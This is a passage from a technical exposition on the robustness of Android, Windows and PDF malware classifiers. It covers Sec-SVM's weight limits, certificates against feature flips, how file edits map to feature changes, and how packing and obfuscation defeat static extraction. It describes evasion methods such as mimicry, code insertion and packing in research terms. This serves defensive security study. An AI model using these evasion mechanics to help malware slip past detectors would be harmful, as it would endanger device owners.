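The proof uses two facts. First, a change of size s can raise an app's loss by at most s‖w‖*, so the whole budget c can raise the total loss by at most c‖w‖*. Second, the attacker can reach this maximum by using the whole budget on an app that the classifier already gets wrong. That app's loss is already positive, so any further drop in its score raises the loss by the same amount.

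The theorem requires that the training set not be linearly separable, meaning that every choice of weights and bias misclassifies at least one app. If a classifier gets every app right by a wide margin, the attacker must use some of the budget before causing any loss, and the formula is only an upper bound. The permitted changes must also be bounded and symmetric, so that the attacker can raise a weighted sum as much as lower it. Every norm limit meets both conditions. A rule that lets attackers add features but not remove them is not symmetric, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

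The four malicious samples from the earlier test set show how much a shared budget differs from a limit on each app. Both cases below use an ℓ1 budget of 1.

| Sample | Score | Ordinary loss | Loss with one shared budget | Loss with a budget for each app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| D | −0.3 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | | 1.8 | 3.0 | 5.4 |

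The attacker with a shared budget uses it all on sample D and raises the total by 1.2, the largest weight, as the theorem predicts. If each of m apps has its own budget, the total change can be m times as large. Xu and colleagues consider that too pessimistic for random noise, which rarely hits every sample in its worst direction at once. But the limit on each app is the better model for malware, because malware authors each edit their own files without using up one another's budgets, and because a certificate covers a single app.

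Ordinary training provides little protection. Setting the derivatives of the two objectives equal shows that a support vector machine with the penalty ½ w·w is trained as if an attacker had an ℓ2 budget of ‖w‖₂/C shared across all the training apps. If training with C = 1 had produced the six-feature detector, the budget would be about 2, roughly enough to flip one feature in each of two apps in a training set that may contain tens of thousands.

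### Which penalty suits which attack

The theorem also links the type of penalty to the type of attack. When an attacker changes a few features completely, the changes are bounded in ℓ1 norm, and the matching penalty is the largest absolute weight. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) tested this on spam and malicious PDF files in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*. They trained support vector machines that differed only in the penalty, using sets of 250 legitimate and 250 malicious samples, and repeated each test five times. The spam filter had 200 yes/no features for words. The PDF detector counted 114 keywords, and the simulated attacker could only increase the counts because removing keywords may break a file.

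In both tests, the classifier trained with a penalty on its largest weight lost accuracy most slowly as the attacker changed more features. On images of handwritten digits, the standard penalty gave more security against an attacker who alters every pixel a little. Neither penalty is safer in general, but Drebin's standard penalty is suited to small changes spread across many features, and yes/no features cannot change by small amounts.

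### How Sec-SVM limits the weights

Demontis and colleagues applied the same idea to Drebin when they designed Sec-SVM. They kept the standard support vector machine's objective and added a lower and an upper limit for every weight:

w_k^lb ≤ w_k ≤ w_k^ub for every feature k

They chose to limit each weight rather than penalize the largest one because limits can differ between features. A developer who knows that a feature is hard for attackers to change can allow its weight a wider range. In their experiments, however, all features shared the same two limits because it is difficult to establish which ones are hard to manipulate.

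Training proceeds in small steps:

1. Start with random weights inside the limits.
2. Draw a random group of training apps and find those that are misclassified or less than 1 from the boundary.
3. Shrink all weights slightly. Then raise the weights of features in the malicious apps found in step 2, and lower the weights of features in the benign ones.
4. Move any weight that has crossed a limit back to that limit.
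5. Adjust the bias, which has no limit, and repeat until the objective hardly changes.

Steps 1 to 3 and 5 are stochastic gradient descent, a common way to train a support vector machine. Only step 4 is specific to Sec-SVM, and it adds almost no computation. The problem remains convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

To choose the limits, Demontis and colleagues tried upper limits of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 and lower limits of −0.1, −0.5 and −1. They scored each pair on held-out apps by the detection rate at 1% false positives plus a hundredth of the average detection rate under attacks of increasing size. The small factor kept them from sacrificing much ordinary accuracy for robustness. The chosen upper limit was larger in magnitude than the lower one, so the most a single benign feature could lower the score was less than the most a single malicious feature could raise it.

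Sec-SVM caps the dual norm of the weights instead of minimising the worst-case hinge loss, and its objective contains no ε. If no weight exceeds 0.5 in absolute value, an app with score s has a certified ℓ1 radius of at least s/0.5. An app that scores 1, the hinge loss's target, is certified for two feature flips, and one that scores 7.5 is certified for fifteen.

### Why a limit on the weights needs the hinge loss

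A small largest weight does not by itself make a classifier robust. Dividing all of Drebin's weights and its bias by five would lower its largest weight from 2.5 to Sec-SVM's 0.5, but like any rescaling, it would not change any certificate.

The limit has an effect only because the hinge loss fixes the scale. After the division, an app that used to score 1 scores 0.2, and its loss rises from 0 to 0.8. Training under the limit cannot enlarge the strongest weights, so it must recover the lost scores by giving more weight to other features.

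Limiting the size of the weights enlarges the guarantee only if apps have enough informative features. Suppose a developer capped every weight in the six-feature detector at 0.5 in absolute value and left the bias at −1.2. Sample A would score 0.8, and its certificate would shrink from two flips to one, because the cap would lower the score more than it lowered the largest weight. Real apps have a median of about 200 Drebin strings, so training has far more features to use.

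To compare classifiers, a developer therefore needs a measure that doesn't depend on scale. Demontis, Russu and colleagues use evenness, which is the average absolute weight divided by the largest. It ranges from 1/d, when only one of the d weights is nonzero, to 1, when all have the same size. For the six-feature detector it is 0.65, and giving sample A's four features equal weights raises it to 0.92. In the Android experiments, the heaviest of the features that attackers changed most often had 0.25% of the total absolute weight in Drebin and 0.04% in Sec-SVM. With 10,000 features, equal weights would each be 0.01% of the total, so Sec-SVM spread its weights rather than just shrinking them.

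### The 2017 experiments on Android malware

Demontis and colleagues used 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. An app counted as malicious if at least five antivirus scanners flagged it and as benign if none did. In each of ten runs, they drew 60,000 apps at random, trained the classifiers on half of them and gave the other half to the simulated attackers. They tested the classifiers on the remaining apps. Of more than a million features, they kept the 10,000 whose frequency differed most between malware and benign apps.

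Drebin and Sec-SVM were compared with two other linear classifiers. One, MCS-SVM, averages 50 support vector machines, each trained on a random 80% of the apps and half of the features. Averaging also evens out the weights and still produces a single linear score. The other was a Sec-SVM restricted to manifest features, which the simulated attackers could not remove.

Without an attack, MCS-SVM did best, detecting more than 96% of malware at 1% false positives. Drebin and the full Sec-SVM were slightly behind. Restricting Sec-SVM to manifest features, to avoid removable ones, made detection much worse.

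The attackers differed in what they knew:

| Attacker | Knowledge | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | The trained weights | Changes the permitted features with the largest weights first |
| Limited knowledge | The feature set, the learning algorithm and similar apps | Trains a substitute classifier and attacks its weights |
| Mimicry | The feature set and similar apps | Makes malware resemble benign apps, starting with the features whose frequencies differ most |
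| Obfuscator | Nothing about the detector | Runs a commercial tool that disguises code |

The full-knowledge attacker reduced detection to 60% after two changes for Drebin and fifteen for Sec-SVM. The paper describes this as an improvement of about ten times, but it is 7.5 times. The ratio between the largest weights is five. It differs from 7.5 because the number of changes an attacker needs also depends on how high the apps score and how quickly the weights decrease after the largest. MCS-SVM, whose largest weight averaged about 1, had a better detection rate than Sec-SVM on unmodified apps but was less secure.

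Against Drebin, most of the attacker's frequent changes added features that are rare in malware and that the classifier treated as strong signs of a benign app. Sec-SVM's lower limit made such additions less useful, so the attacker mostly removed features that are common in malware. Removing features is harder than adding them, which gives Sec-SVM a further advantage that the count of changes does not reflect.

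An attacker with limited knowledge again had to make many more changes to evade Sec-SVM than to evade the other classifiers. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives limited protection when an attacker can collect similar apps and train a substitute.

The mimicry attack was less effective for the same number of changes because it does not use the classifier's weights. But after many changes, the malware vectors had almost the same feature frequencies as the benign ones, even though the attacker had not removed any manifest features. Demontis and colleagues conclude that no learning algorithm can separate such data with satisfactory accuracy. Changing the weights cannot fix this, because a classifier must give identical vectors identical scores. Better protection would require features that are harder to imitate.

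The obfuscation tests used about 1,500 malicious apps from other collections. DexGuard, a commercial tool that protects legitimate apps from reverse engineering, had transformed each app in seven ways, which gave about 10,500 files. The detection rate at 1% false positives never fell below 90% for any classifier. Encrypting whole classes of code had the largest effect, but even that left the manifest features largely intact.

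This result is limited evidence of robustness because the tool does not choose its changes based on the classifier's weights, and some of the original apps were also in the collection used for training. Demontis and colleagues also excluded tools that encrypt an app's entire code, which they expected might defeat static analysis completely.

### Which of these results amount to certificates

Only the full-knowledge curve is also a certified accuracy, because that attacker always makes the most damaging permitted flips. The curve is an average over test apps and ten trained classifiers, so it does not identify which apps are safe. To certify a particular app, the developer still has to count how many flips that app's score can withstand before its classification changes. The curve also does not cover the removal of manifest features, because the simulated attacker could not remove them.

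The other curves measure performance against particular attackers. For example, Sec-SVM might have done worse against the attacker with a substitute classifier if that attacker had used better data. The 90% in the obfuscation tests doesn't certify any app, since a targeted change of the same size could be more effective.

Li and colleagues noted in their survey that researchers had evaluated the security of malware detectors empirically rather than rigorously, and that no theory showed that a defence that works on the training set will also work on other adversarial examples. For a linear classifier, the developer can solve the first problem in feature space by calculating a certificate for any app after training. The second problem remains, because low worst-case losses on the training apps do not guarantee that future malware will score high enough to have a certificate.

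### The conflict with sparse weights

A classifier is sparse if most of its weights are zero. Sparse classifiers take less memory, run faster, and give verdicts that are easier to understand. Demontis and colleagues point out that they are also easy to evade when an attacker can change a few features completely, because the few remaining weights have to be large. As Sec-SVM's limits on the weights tighten, more weights end up at the upper or lower limit and few are zero.

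The conflict depends on how one measures the change. In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) studied attackers under an ℓ∞ limit, who may change every feature by a small amount. They proved that a linear classifier can resist such changes better if it first reduces its input to a sparse form, and confirmed this on handwritten digits. The dual norm explains why sparsity can help here. Under ℓ∞, every weak feature the classifier uses adds to the damage, while under ℓ1 extra weak features do not.

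Demontis, Russu and colleagues propose a compromise for ℓ1 attacks, a penalty that mixes the two dual norms:

(1 − ρ) × (sum of absolute weights) + ρ × (largest absolute weight)

Raising ρ from 0 toward 1 makes the weights more even and leaves fewer of them at zero. In the spam and PDF tests, this penalty produced much sparser classifiers with a modest loss of security. On PDF malware, the classifier trained with it was more secure than the standard support vector machine, even though its weights were less even. The attacker could only add keywords, so the size of the positive weights did not affect security, but the measure of evenness counts all weights alike.

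The weights of a detector with 10,000 features fit in 80 kilobytes even at 64-bit precision, so saving memory is a weak reason to accept less robustness. The loss of clear explanations is more serious. Drebin can explain a verdict by listing a few features with large weights, but if a hundred features contribute nearly equally, the phone's owner learns little from a list of the top five.

### Hardened linear detectors in 2025 and 2026

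Sec-SVM is still the usual example of a robust linear detector for Android, and McFadden and colleagues describe it that way. It was entered in a 2025 competition for robust Android malware detection at the IEEE conference SaTML, as were two other linear detectors, the original Drebin and SVM-CB. The competition accepted only detectors with a false positive rate below 1%. SVM-CB limits weights as Sec-SVM does, but its purpose is to cope with the natural evolution of malware, so it limits the weights of features whose usefulness changes over time.

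All three lost to *DeepTrust*, a sequence of neural networks in which one network makes the final decision for each app. It beat the next-best entrant by up to 266% when the attacker altered feature vectors and by up to 217% when the attacker altered the apps themselves. But these results only cover particular attacks, and DeepTrust has no certificate. It is designed to hinder attackers who improve their changes step by step. The best change is easy to find against a linear classifier but hard to find against DeepTrust, so some of its lead may be due to attacks missing changes that would have fooled it.

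Herzog and colleagues report less favourable results for Sec-SVM itself. With all weights between −0.5 and 0.5, its F1 score on unmodified apps from 2022 to 2024 was 26.9%, compared with 30.5% for Drebin. Even when attackers chose code fragments from benign apps at random and could add no more than 100, 68.5% of the malware that Sec-SVM had detected evaded it, about the same as the 66.8% for Drebin.

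Adding some of the modified malware to the training data every month, with correct labels, did not stop the attacks. Drebin was still fully evaded. With the strongest attack, 86% to 90% of the malware that Sec-SVM would otherwise detect still evaded it, and Sec-SVM's F1 score was no higher than 5.5%.

These figures are consistent with the fifteen changes of 2017. A limit of 0.5 reduces the effect of each flip, but an attacker who can make hundreds of flips can succeed even if each has a small effect. One code fragment can also switch on several features at once. This matters more with evenly spread weights, because Sec-SVM relies on many features that may be redundant. If ten features always appear together, spreading weight across them raises the number of flips in the certificate without raising the number of edits the attacker has to make.

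## When a guarantee about features becomes a guarantee about files

A certificate for fifteen flips covers changes to a feature vector, but attackers edit files. A single edit may flip one feature, several hundred or none, depending on how features are extracted. In their survey, Li and colleagues argue that the main difficulty in building a robust malware detector lies in feature extraction.

### The argument for robust feature extraction

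Li and colleagues treat a detector as feature extraction φ followed by a classifier, which compares its score f(x) with a threshold τ. For the linear detectors described so far, τ is 0. If similar files always have similar feature vectors, and similar vectors always get the same verdict, then similar files get the same verdict. For a linear classifier, a developer can calculate analytically how much the vector can change without changing the verdict. Li and colleagues conclude that the main challenge lies in feature extraction.

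Their definitions use three functions. Γ(z, z′) measures how much manipulation turns file z into file z′. C(x, x′) measures how much vector x must change to become x′, for example by counting flips. An oracle O(z, z′) returns whether two files have the same functionality. In practice the oracle is a malware analyst or a sandbox, since no program can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike.

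| Property | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Representation robustness | Same functionality, Γ(z, z′) close to 0 | P(C(φ(z), φ(z′)) ≤ ε) > 1 − η |
| Classification robustness | C(x, x′) ≤ ε | f(x) > τ and f(x′) > τ |
| Detection robustness | Same functionality, Γ(z, z′) large | P(C(φ(z), φ(z′)) ≤ ε) > 1 − η |

Representation robustness means that a small edit that preserves functionality changes the feature vector by at most ε, except with a small probability of at most η. Classification robustness means that a malicious file's vector can change by up to ε and still be classified as malicious. Detection robustness means that the vectors of files that differ greatly but do the same thing are also within ε of each other, with the same limit on the probability of failure.

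The constant ε links feature extraction to classification. If small edits never flip more than two features, a certificate for two flips is enough to cover those edits. The survey restricts ε to values between 0 and 1, so if C counts flips, the definitions cover at most one. To cover more, a developer has to rescale C, for instance by dividing it by the number of features.

### What a linear classifier contributes

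Li and colleagues' definition of classification robustness is best read as a conditional: if f(x) ≥ 0 and C(x, x′) ≤ ε, then f(x′) ≥ 0. Taken literally, the definition requires every vector to score above the threshold, because every vector is at distance 0 from itself, and only a classifier that flags all files satisfies that.

Even the conditional is too strong if it has to hold for every vector. Any yes/no vector can be turned into any other by flipping one feature at a time, so if no single flip could change a malicious verdict to a benign one, then either every vector would be classified as malicious or none would. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) makes a similar point about classifiers with continuous inputs. The verdict must jump somewhere unless it is the same for every input, and only the underlying score can change gradually.

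The conditional must therefore refer to a particular app. For each app, the developer can calculate exactly how many feature flips the verdict withstands, but that number may be zero, as it is for sample B, the app with only the SEND_SMS permission and the suspicious URL. The classifier therefore remains part of the problem, because calculating its robustness does not make it robust.

Gimenez and colleagues use a definition of robustness for files that is already a conditional statement. It allows the attacker any number of permitted edits, but it can hold for every program without being trivial because the edits need not be reversible. For example, an attacker who can add material but not remove it can't always turn one file into another.

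### Does robustness depend on extraction alone?

The survey adapted its definition of representation robustness from a theory that makes a stronger claim. In *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) split a classifier into feature extraction and a simple decision, such as a linear one. They compare it with an oracle that has its own features, such as a human looking at a picture or a virtual machine running a PDF file. They call the classifier robust if it very probably gives the same verdict on any two inputs that have the same true label and are close together in the oracle's features.

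They prove that, if the classifier is continuous almost everywhere, its robustness in this sense depends only on feature extraction. A single feature that the oracle doesn't need can be enough to make the classifier not robust. On this account, adding features to a detector can make it both more accurate and easier to fool.

The continuity condition is a problem for yes/no features. It requires that two inputs get the same verdict with probability 1 if their feature vectors are closer than some distance. If that distance is less than one flip, the two vectors must be identical, so the condition is automatically true. The theorem then requires extraction to give identical vectors to all files that are close according to the oracle. If the distance allows a flip, the condition is false for any detector with apps like sample B.

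The choice of norm matters for certificates because they cover changes of a definite size, where the norms differ a great deal. Sec-SVM, whose limits on the weights suit ℓ1 changes, withstood far more flips than Drebin did with the same features. Wang and colleagues' further conclusion that the norm does not matter is correct for arbitrarily small changes, because changes that shrink to zero in one norm shrink to zero in all of them.

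The evidence is better for the weaker claim that extraction matters a lot. Gimenez and colleagues trained the same kinds of classifier on two sets of features for Windows programs. One was EMBER, a widely used set with several thousand features. The other was a set of 40 features, such as the number of sections in the file, that they picked by hand because an attacker without the source code would find them hard to change. They then ran eight automated attacks on 200 correctly detected malware samples.

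| Classifier | Samples no attack got past the detector, EMBER | Same, hand-picked features | ROC AUC, EMBER | ROC AUC, hand-picked features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 0% | 93.5% | 88.6% | 83.7% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 75.0% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 92.3% |
| Random forest | 81.0% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 94.6% |
| Neural network | 82.0% | 100% | 91.6% | 89.9% |

ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Every classifier lost some accuracy with the hand-picked features but became much harder to evade. The 100% is not a guarantee, because it was measured against particular attacks, each limited to 60 seconds per sample and with no access to the classifiers' internals. Still, it is hard to explain such a large gain across four very different classifiers by anything other than the features.

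### An attacker does not choose files at random

Representation robustness holds only with some probability, and the survey's definition does not specify what is random. If the probability refers to edits, it gives little protection, because attackers look for the exceptions. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested detectors with an automated search that kept 48 variants of a file at a time for up to 20 generations, or up to 960 variants in one round. If 1% of edits moved the vector by more than ε and the search picked edits at random, a full round would find about ten of them. The search should do better than that, because it uses the classifier's scores to steer towards variants that look more benign.

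The probability is more useful if it is the share of malicious files for which every permitted edit meets the requirement. Suppose that for 95% of malware, no permitted edit flips more than two features, and that the classifier detects 60% of malware with a certificate for at least two flips. In the worst case, the other 5% all fall within that 60%, so at least 55% of malware is guaranteed to be detected after any single permitted edit. The attacker can choose any permitted edit but can't change which files are in the 5%, although a malware author who knew what those files had in common could write new malware like them.

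### Large changes to the file

Representation robustness covers only small manipulations. Li and colleagues point out that attackers who search directly among working files may change them a lot, which calls into question the value of studies on small perturbations. The PDF experiments support this concern. The smallest successful change that Chen and colleagues' automated search found against an ordinary neural network altered 49 features. An attack can also start from a benign document and insert the malicious part of another file. The ordinary network detected none of the 250 working files made this way.

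Detection robustness is meant to cover such cases, but Drebin's feature extraction cannot satisfy it for any small ε. An attacker can add unused code from benign apps without affecting what the malware does, and each new string that Drebin recognises flips another feature. Training cannot change this because it only sets the weights. The survey therefore credits Sec-SVM only with classification robustness.

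Because the amount of manipulation in a file is hard to measure, researchers often measure the change in the feature vector instead. The survey justifies this with an assumption it calls smoothness, which is that a small manipulation that preserves functionality produces a small change in features. Smoothness is representation robustness stated without a probability, so a study that assumes it has not shown that its feature extraction is robust, and claiming otherwise would be circular.

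### Detectors that are not linear

In the survey's argument, the classifier is linear, although many detectors use neural networks. One of the survey's examples is MalConv, a network that reads a Windows program as a sequence of up to about two million bytes. Li and colleagues treat its early layers as feature extraction and its final layers as the classifier. A developer can divide any network that ends in a linear layer this way, treating everything before that layer as feature extraction.

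In a neural network with a linear last layer, the linear guarantee applies to the learned features that enter that layer, but the earlier layers can magnify a change to the input before it reaches those features. If they magnify it by at most a factor of L, the certified radius for the input is the radius for the features divided by L. Pfrommer and colleagues make the same correction for the initial map in their networks. *Lipschitz Thinking* explains that all feed-forward networks made from standard layers, other than attention layers, have a finite L. It is hard to find L and keep it low enough for the radius to be useful. Multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives a valid value, but for ten layers that each at most double a change, that value is 1,024, so the radius for the features must be divided by 1,024.

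*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) avoids this multiplication by adding random noise to the input of a learned feature encoder. It proves that a transformed measure of the features' stability changes by at most 1/σ times the size of the input change, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The proof requires continuous inputs, but a program's bytes are discrete. Inserting one byte near the start of a file also shifts all the later ones, so a position-by-position comparison would show a very large change. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) adapts the use of noise to malware by removing or disturbing groups of features. To certify robustness to file edits, a developer would still have to establish which groups an edit can affect.

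### From flips to edits

For yes/no features and a linear classifier, the survey's argument has an exact version that needs neither probabilities nor a vague notion of similarity. The developer lists the permitted edits and proves that no single edit can flip more than L features. Let z₀ be the original file and z_m the file after m permitted edits. Each edit changes at most L positions of the feature vector, so φ(z₀) and φ(z_m) differ in at most mL positions. If the original vector has a certificate for k flips, the verdict is still malicious whenever mL ≤ k. The guarantee therefore covers up to k/L edits, rounded down.

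| Flips the certificate covers | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, as for sample A | 2 edits | 1 edit | None | None |
| 15 | 15 edits | 7 edits | 5 edits | None |

Sample A shows what goes wrong when a developer forgets to account for L. Its score is 2.2, and its certificate covers any two flips. Suppose a single edit hides part of the code from feature extraction and adds a common library. The device-ID call and the suspicious URL disappear from the vector, and the interface-library call appears. That one edit flips three features, one more than the certificate covers.

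| Effect of the edit | Change in score | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | | 2.2 |
| Device-ID call disappears | −0.9 | 1.3 |
| Suspicious URL disappears | −0.7 | 0.6 |
| Interface-library call appears | −0.8 | −0.2 |

One edit flipped three features and made the malware look benign. The certificate is still correct because it covered only two flips. With L = 3, it covers ⌊2/3⌋ = 0 edits, so the developer could not have promised anything about edits of this kind.

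The limit L must hold for every version of the file along the way, because one edit can increase the number of features that the next one flips. For example, adding a permission to an app's manifest flips one of Drebin's features if the app's code never uses that permission, but two if an earlier edit added code that uses it.

This rule only requires mapping an edited file to its vector. A developer does not have to reconstruct a working file from a vector, as an attacker who starts from the feature space must. The guarantee may be conservative, however, because it treats every edit as if it made the L most damaging flips. Gimenez and colleagues are more precise in their proofs, where they record the actual change in the features, φ(T(P)) − φ(P), that each transformation T causes in a program P, and add up these changes over a series of edits. With a linear classifier, each change lowers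 or raises the score by a definite amount. If no edit can lower the score by more than D at any stage, the verdict withstands f(x)/D edits, rounded down.

An edit that adds the interface-library call, the sharing intent filter and the device-ID call together lowers sample B's score from 0.7 to 0.3, and repeating it has no further effect. The verdict therefore stays the same after any number of these edits. The rule with L covers none of them, because sample B has no certificate for even one flip. An edit's effect also depends on the program. The same edit would lower sample A's score by 1.3, because sample A already has the device-ID call, so adding it again does not raise the score.

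Gimenez and colleagues assume that these possible changes form a finite set. This is always true with yes/no features, since each feature can only go up by one, go down by one or stay the same. The developer needs to know which changes can really occur. For ERDALT, the detector that learns what attackers can do, they estimated these changes from 1,033 modified programs, but the full set could include a more damaging edit that the sample missed.

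### Finding L for a real extractor

To prove a value of L, a developer has to define what counts as one edit and then show from the feature extractor's rules that the limit holds for every file an attacker might submit. Running the extractor on thousands of edited files gives only a lower bound on L, because an untested file's features may change more. The proof also has to cover the exact version of the extractor in use and files that make it fail or stop early.

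The value of L depends mostly on what counts as one edit. If one edit to an Android app means adding or deleting one permission line in the manifest, L for Drebin is at least 2. If one edit can insert a fragment of code, the fragment can contain any number of strings that Drebin recognises, so the only obvious limit on L is the total number of features.

Chen and colleagues derived limits of this kind for PDF files. A PDF consists of objects that refer to one another, and software can arrange them as a tree. Hidost, the feature extractor they used, records which paths through this tree are present. It produced 3,514 yes/no features from their training files. They counted any change inside one of the 42 main branches as a single edit. Every path in a branch starts with the branch's name, so a change there can only affect the features for those paths. The metadata branch has 4 features, while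 the branch for the document's pages has 1,195.

Some extractors allow no such limit. PDFrate, another detector, counts pages, keywords and similar items. Chen and colleagues point out that inserting pages can raise the page count to the largest number the computer can store and increase many other counts as well.

For Hidost, L is at least 1,195, so under the k/L rule a certificate would have to cover changes to more than a third of all the features to cover one edit. The developer also knows which features change together, which allows a better method. For a linear classifier, the developer adds up the damage from all the harmful flips within each branch, sorts the branches by that total, and subtracts the largest totals from the score. This is the earlier calculation for single flips, with groups in place of features.

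In the six-feature example, the two groups could be the manifest and the code. If an edit can change any of the features in one group, editing the code can lower sample A's score by up to 2.4 and editing the manifest can lower it by up to 2.3, so sample A can't be certified against even one edit. If edits can only add features, those drops shrink to 0.8 and 0.5, and the verdict stays the same even if both groups are edited.

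Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to neural networks. Their method bounds the network's output over every permitted combination of feature values in a branch, and training then reduces the worst case within those bounds. The table shows the share of 3,416 malicious test files for which they could prove that the verdict stays malicious.

| Network | False positive rate | Deletions in one branch | Deletions in two branches | Insertions in one branch | Insertions in all 42 branches |
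|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.07% | 90.25% | 49.82% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained for changes to one branch | 0.56% | 99.68% | 85.28% | 91.86% | 0% |
| Also trained for unlimited insertions | 1.89% | 99.03% | 58.58% | 99.00% | 88.99% |

The ordinary network classified 99.95% of unaltered files correctly but had no proven protection against insertions. The other two show that a classifier can have a guarantee stated in terms of a file's structure and still be highly accurate, although protection against unlimited insertions raised the false positive rate above 1%. These results come from about 19,000 PDFs, and the rates might be worse on a larger and more varied collection.

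The proofs cover many vectors that no working malware can have. To see how much this matters, Chen and colleagues took 495 vectors that an unrestricted attack had altered and built a PDF from each. The networks they tested detected an average of 0.62% of the altered vectors. When they extracted features from the new PDFs, detection rose to 35.23%, because the files often did not produce the intended vectors. In 94.25% of cases, the attack failed because the network detected the file or the file was no longer malicious.

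A network without a guarantee can still be evaded in practice. The automated search, which edited files directly and checked that they still worked, eventually evaded the ordinary network with every starting file. It also evaded the network trained for changes to one branch, though that took changes to at least 159 features, compared with 49 for the ordinary network. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) reports that defences developed entirely in feature space sometimes fail against real files, and attributes these failures to attack models that have no connection to how malware works. Robustness improved considerably when the attack model kept certain features fixed because the malicious function depends on them.

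The limits for Hidost also depend on how it arranges objects in the tree. Several branches may refer to the same object, and Hidost uses the shortest path to it. If an attacker deletes that path, the object can reappear under another branch, so one deletion in the file may count as changes to two branches. The tree also contains only what the extractor finds in the file. Many PDF readers open documents whose internal length fields are missing or wrong, so a proof about the tree covers an attack only if the extractor finds the objects that the PDF reader will use.

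## What feature extraction misses or misreads

A guarantee about edits depends on a proven limit on how many features one edit can flip. That limit applies to the extractor's output, which may not reflect what the program does. Two programs that behave differently can have the same feature vector. The extractor can miss harmful code that is packed or downloaded later. It can also parse a file differently from the software that opens it, or include content that never runs. All of these failures can make a guarantee less useful, but only a disagreement between the extractor and the software can make it false.

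### Different programs with the same vector

Suppose the author of sample A encrypts the app's code, and the extractor no longer finds the device-ID call or the suspicious URL. Only the SEND_SMS and READ_CONTACTS permissions remain in the vector. The harmless messaging app from the first example has exactly these two features, so both apps score 0.6 and the detector flags both. If the developer lowers the bias from −1.2 to −2.0 to stop flagging the messaging app, both apps score −0.2 and the detector misses the malware. Because the two vectors are identical, any classifier that uses only these six features, linear or not, misclassifies one of the apps.

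A certificate remains true despite a collision like this. At the higher bias, sample A's certificate covers any two flips, so the verdict stays malicious when encrypting the code causes two flips. The certificate also covers the messaging app's vector, so the classifier must also flag that app. In general, if a malicious app has a certificate for k flips, the classifier flags every benign app within k flips of it. At the lower bias, the certificate covers only one flip, so the encrypted version of sample A falls outside the certified radius.

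Collisions occur because feature sets omit information. Drebin does not record how an app's strings are connected. MalConv, as Li and colleagues describe it, reads at most 2 MB of a program, so it cannot distinguish longer programs that differ only in the unread part.

The overlap between the classes limits every classifier. Let P(x) be the share of malware that has vector x after the attack, and Q(x) the share of benign apps that has it. A classifier flags some set R of vectors. Its detection rate is the total of P over R, its false positive rate is the total of Q over R, and

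detection rate − false positive rate ≤ ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two distributions. The limit holds because each vector x in R contributes P(x) − Q(x) to the left-hand side, so the left-hand side is largest when R contains exactly the vectors that are more common in malware than in benign apps. Both distributions add up to 1, so the positive differences have the same total size as the negative ones, which is half the sum of all the absolute differences.

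In the following invented example, the detector has only two features, and the attack hides one or both of them in most malware.

| Features present | Benign apps | Malware before the attack | Malware after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device-ID call and suspicious URL | 1% | 60% | 15% |
| Suspicious URL only | 3% | 15% | 5% |
| Device-ID call only | 16% | 15% | 10% |
| Neither | 80% | 10% | 70% |

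Before the attack, a classifier that flags the first two vectors detects 75% of malware and flags 4% of benign apps, a difference of 71 percentage points. After the attack, it detects 20% of malware, and the difference falls to 16 points. Both differences equal the total variation distance between malware and benign apps, so no other classifier can achieve a larger one. At a false positive rate of 1%, a classifier can detect at most 17% of malware after the attack, and one that flags only the first vector detects 15%.

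With thousands of features, there are too many possible vectors for a developer to calculate the distance by listing them all. Testing a classifier gives a lower bound on the distance. A poor test result does not prove that the classes overlap, since a better classifier might still separate them. Matching feature frequencies, as the mimicry attack on Drebin nearly did, does not prove overlap either, because the same features may occur in different combinations.

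### Packed, encrypted and downloaded code

A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a short routine that restores the program in memory at run time. Static extraction then reads only the routine and a block of random-looking data. An app can also download its harmful code after installation. Gappusin, for example, downloads other malicious apps.

Packing can change far more features than the certified radius of the original program allows. A certificate for the packed file is correct but applies only to the wrapper. The attacker can replace the encrypted program with another one, or put different code on the server, with little or no change to the feature vector. The verdict then stays the same whatever the new code does, so the certificate is irrelevant to whether that code is harmful.

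Flagging every packed file would produce false positives, because legitimate companies pack their software to protect it from copying. In *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) found packing in 75% of the malware that a security company had collected from its customers, but also in up to 50% of the benign programs. They also used a commercial packer on 613 programs from a fresh copy of Windows 10, and more than ten antivirus products flagged 564 of them.

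Android developers also use other forms of obfuscation, such as renaming classes, encrypting strings and making calls indirectly. *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance* (2026) cites an analysis of 114,560 apps in which about 63.5% of the malicious ones used obfuscation. Legitimate apps use it too. In *An Empirical Study of Code Obfuscation Practices in the Google Play Store*, Niroshan, Seneviratne and Seneviratne (2025) examined more than 500,000 apps and found that obfuscation increased by 13% from 2016 to 2023 and was more common among top-ranked apps.

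Aghakhani and colleagues ran nine common packers on 50,724 Windows programs to measure how packing affects learned detectors. They described each program by more than 56,000 static features and trained random forests. Support vector machines and neural networks gave similar results.

| Training programs | Test programs | Benign programs flagged | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed malware and unpacked benign programs | Packed | 23.4% | 3.8% |
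| Both classes packed, every packer except Petite | Packed with Petite | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Both classes packed, every packer except kkrunchy | Packed with kkrunchy | 83.1% | 2.5% |
| Both classes packed, all nine packers | Packed programs found in circulation | 7.3% | 41.8% |

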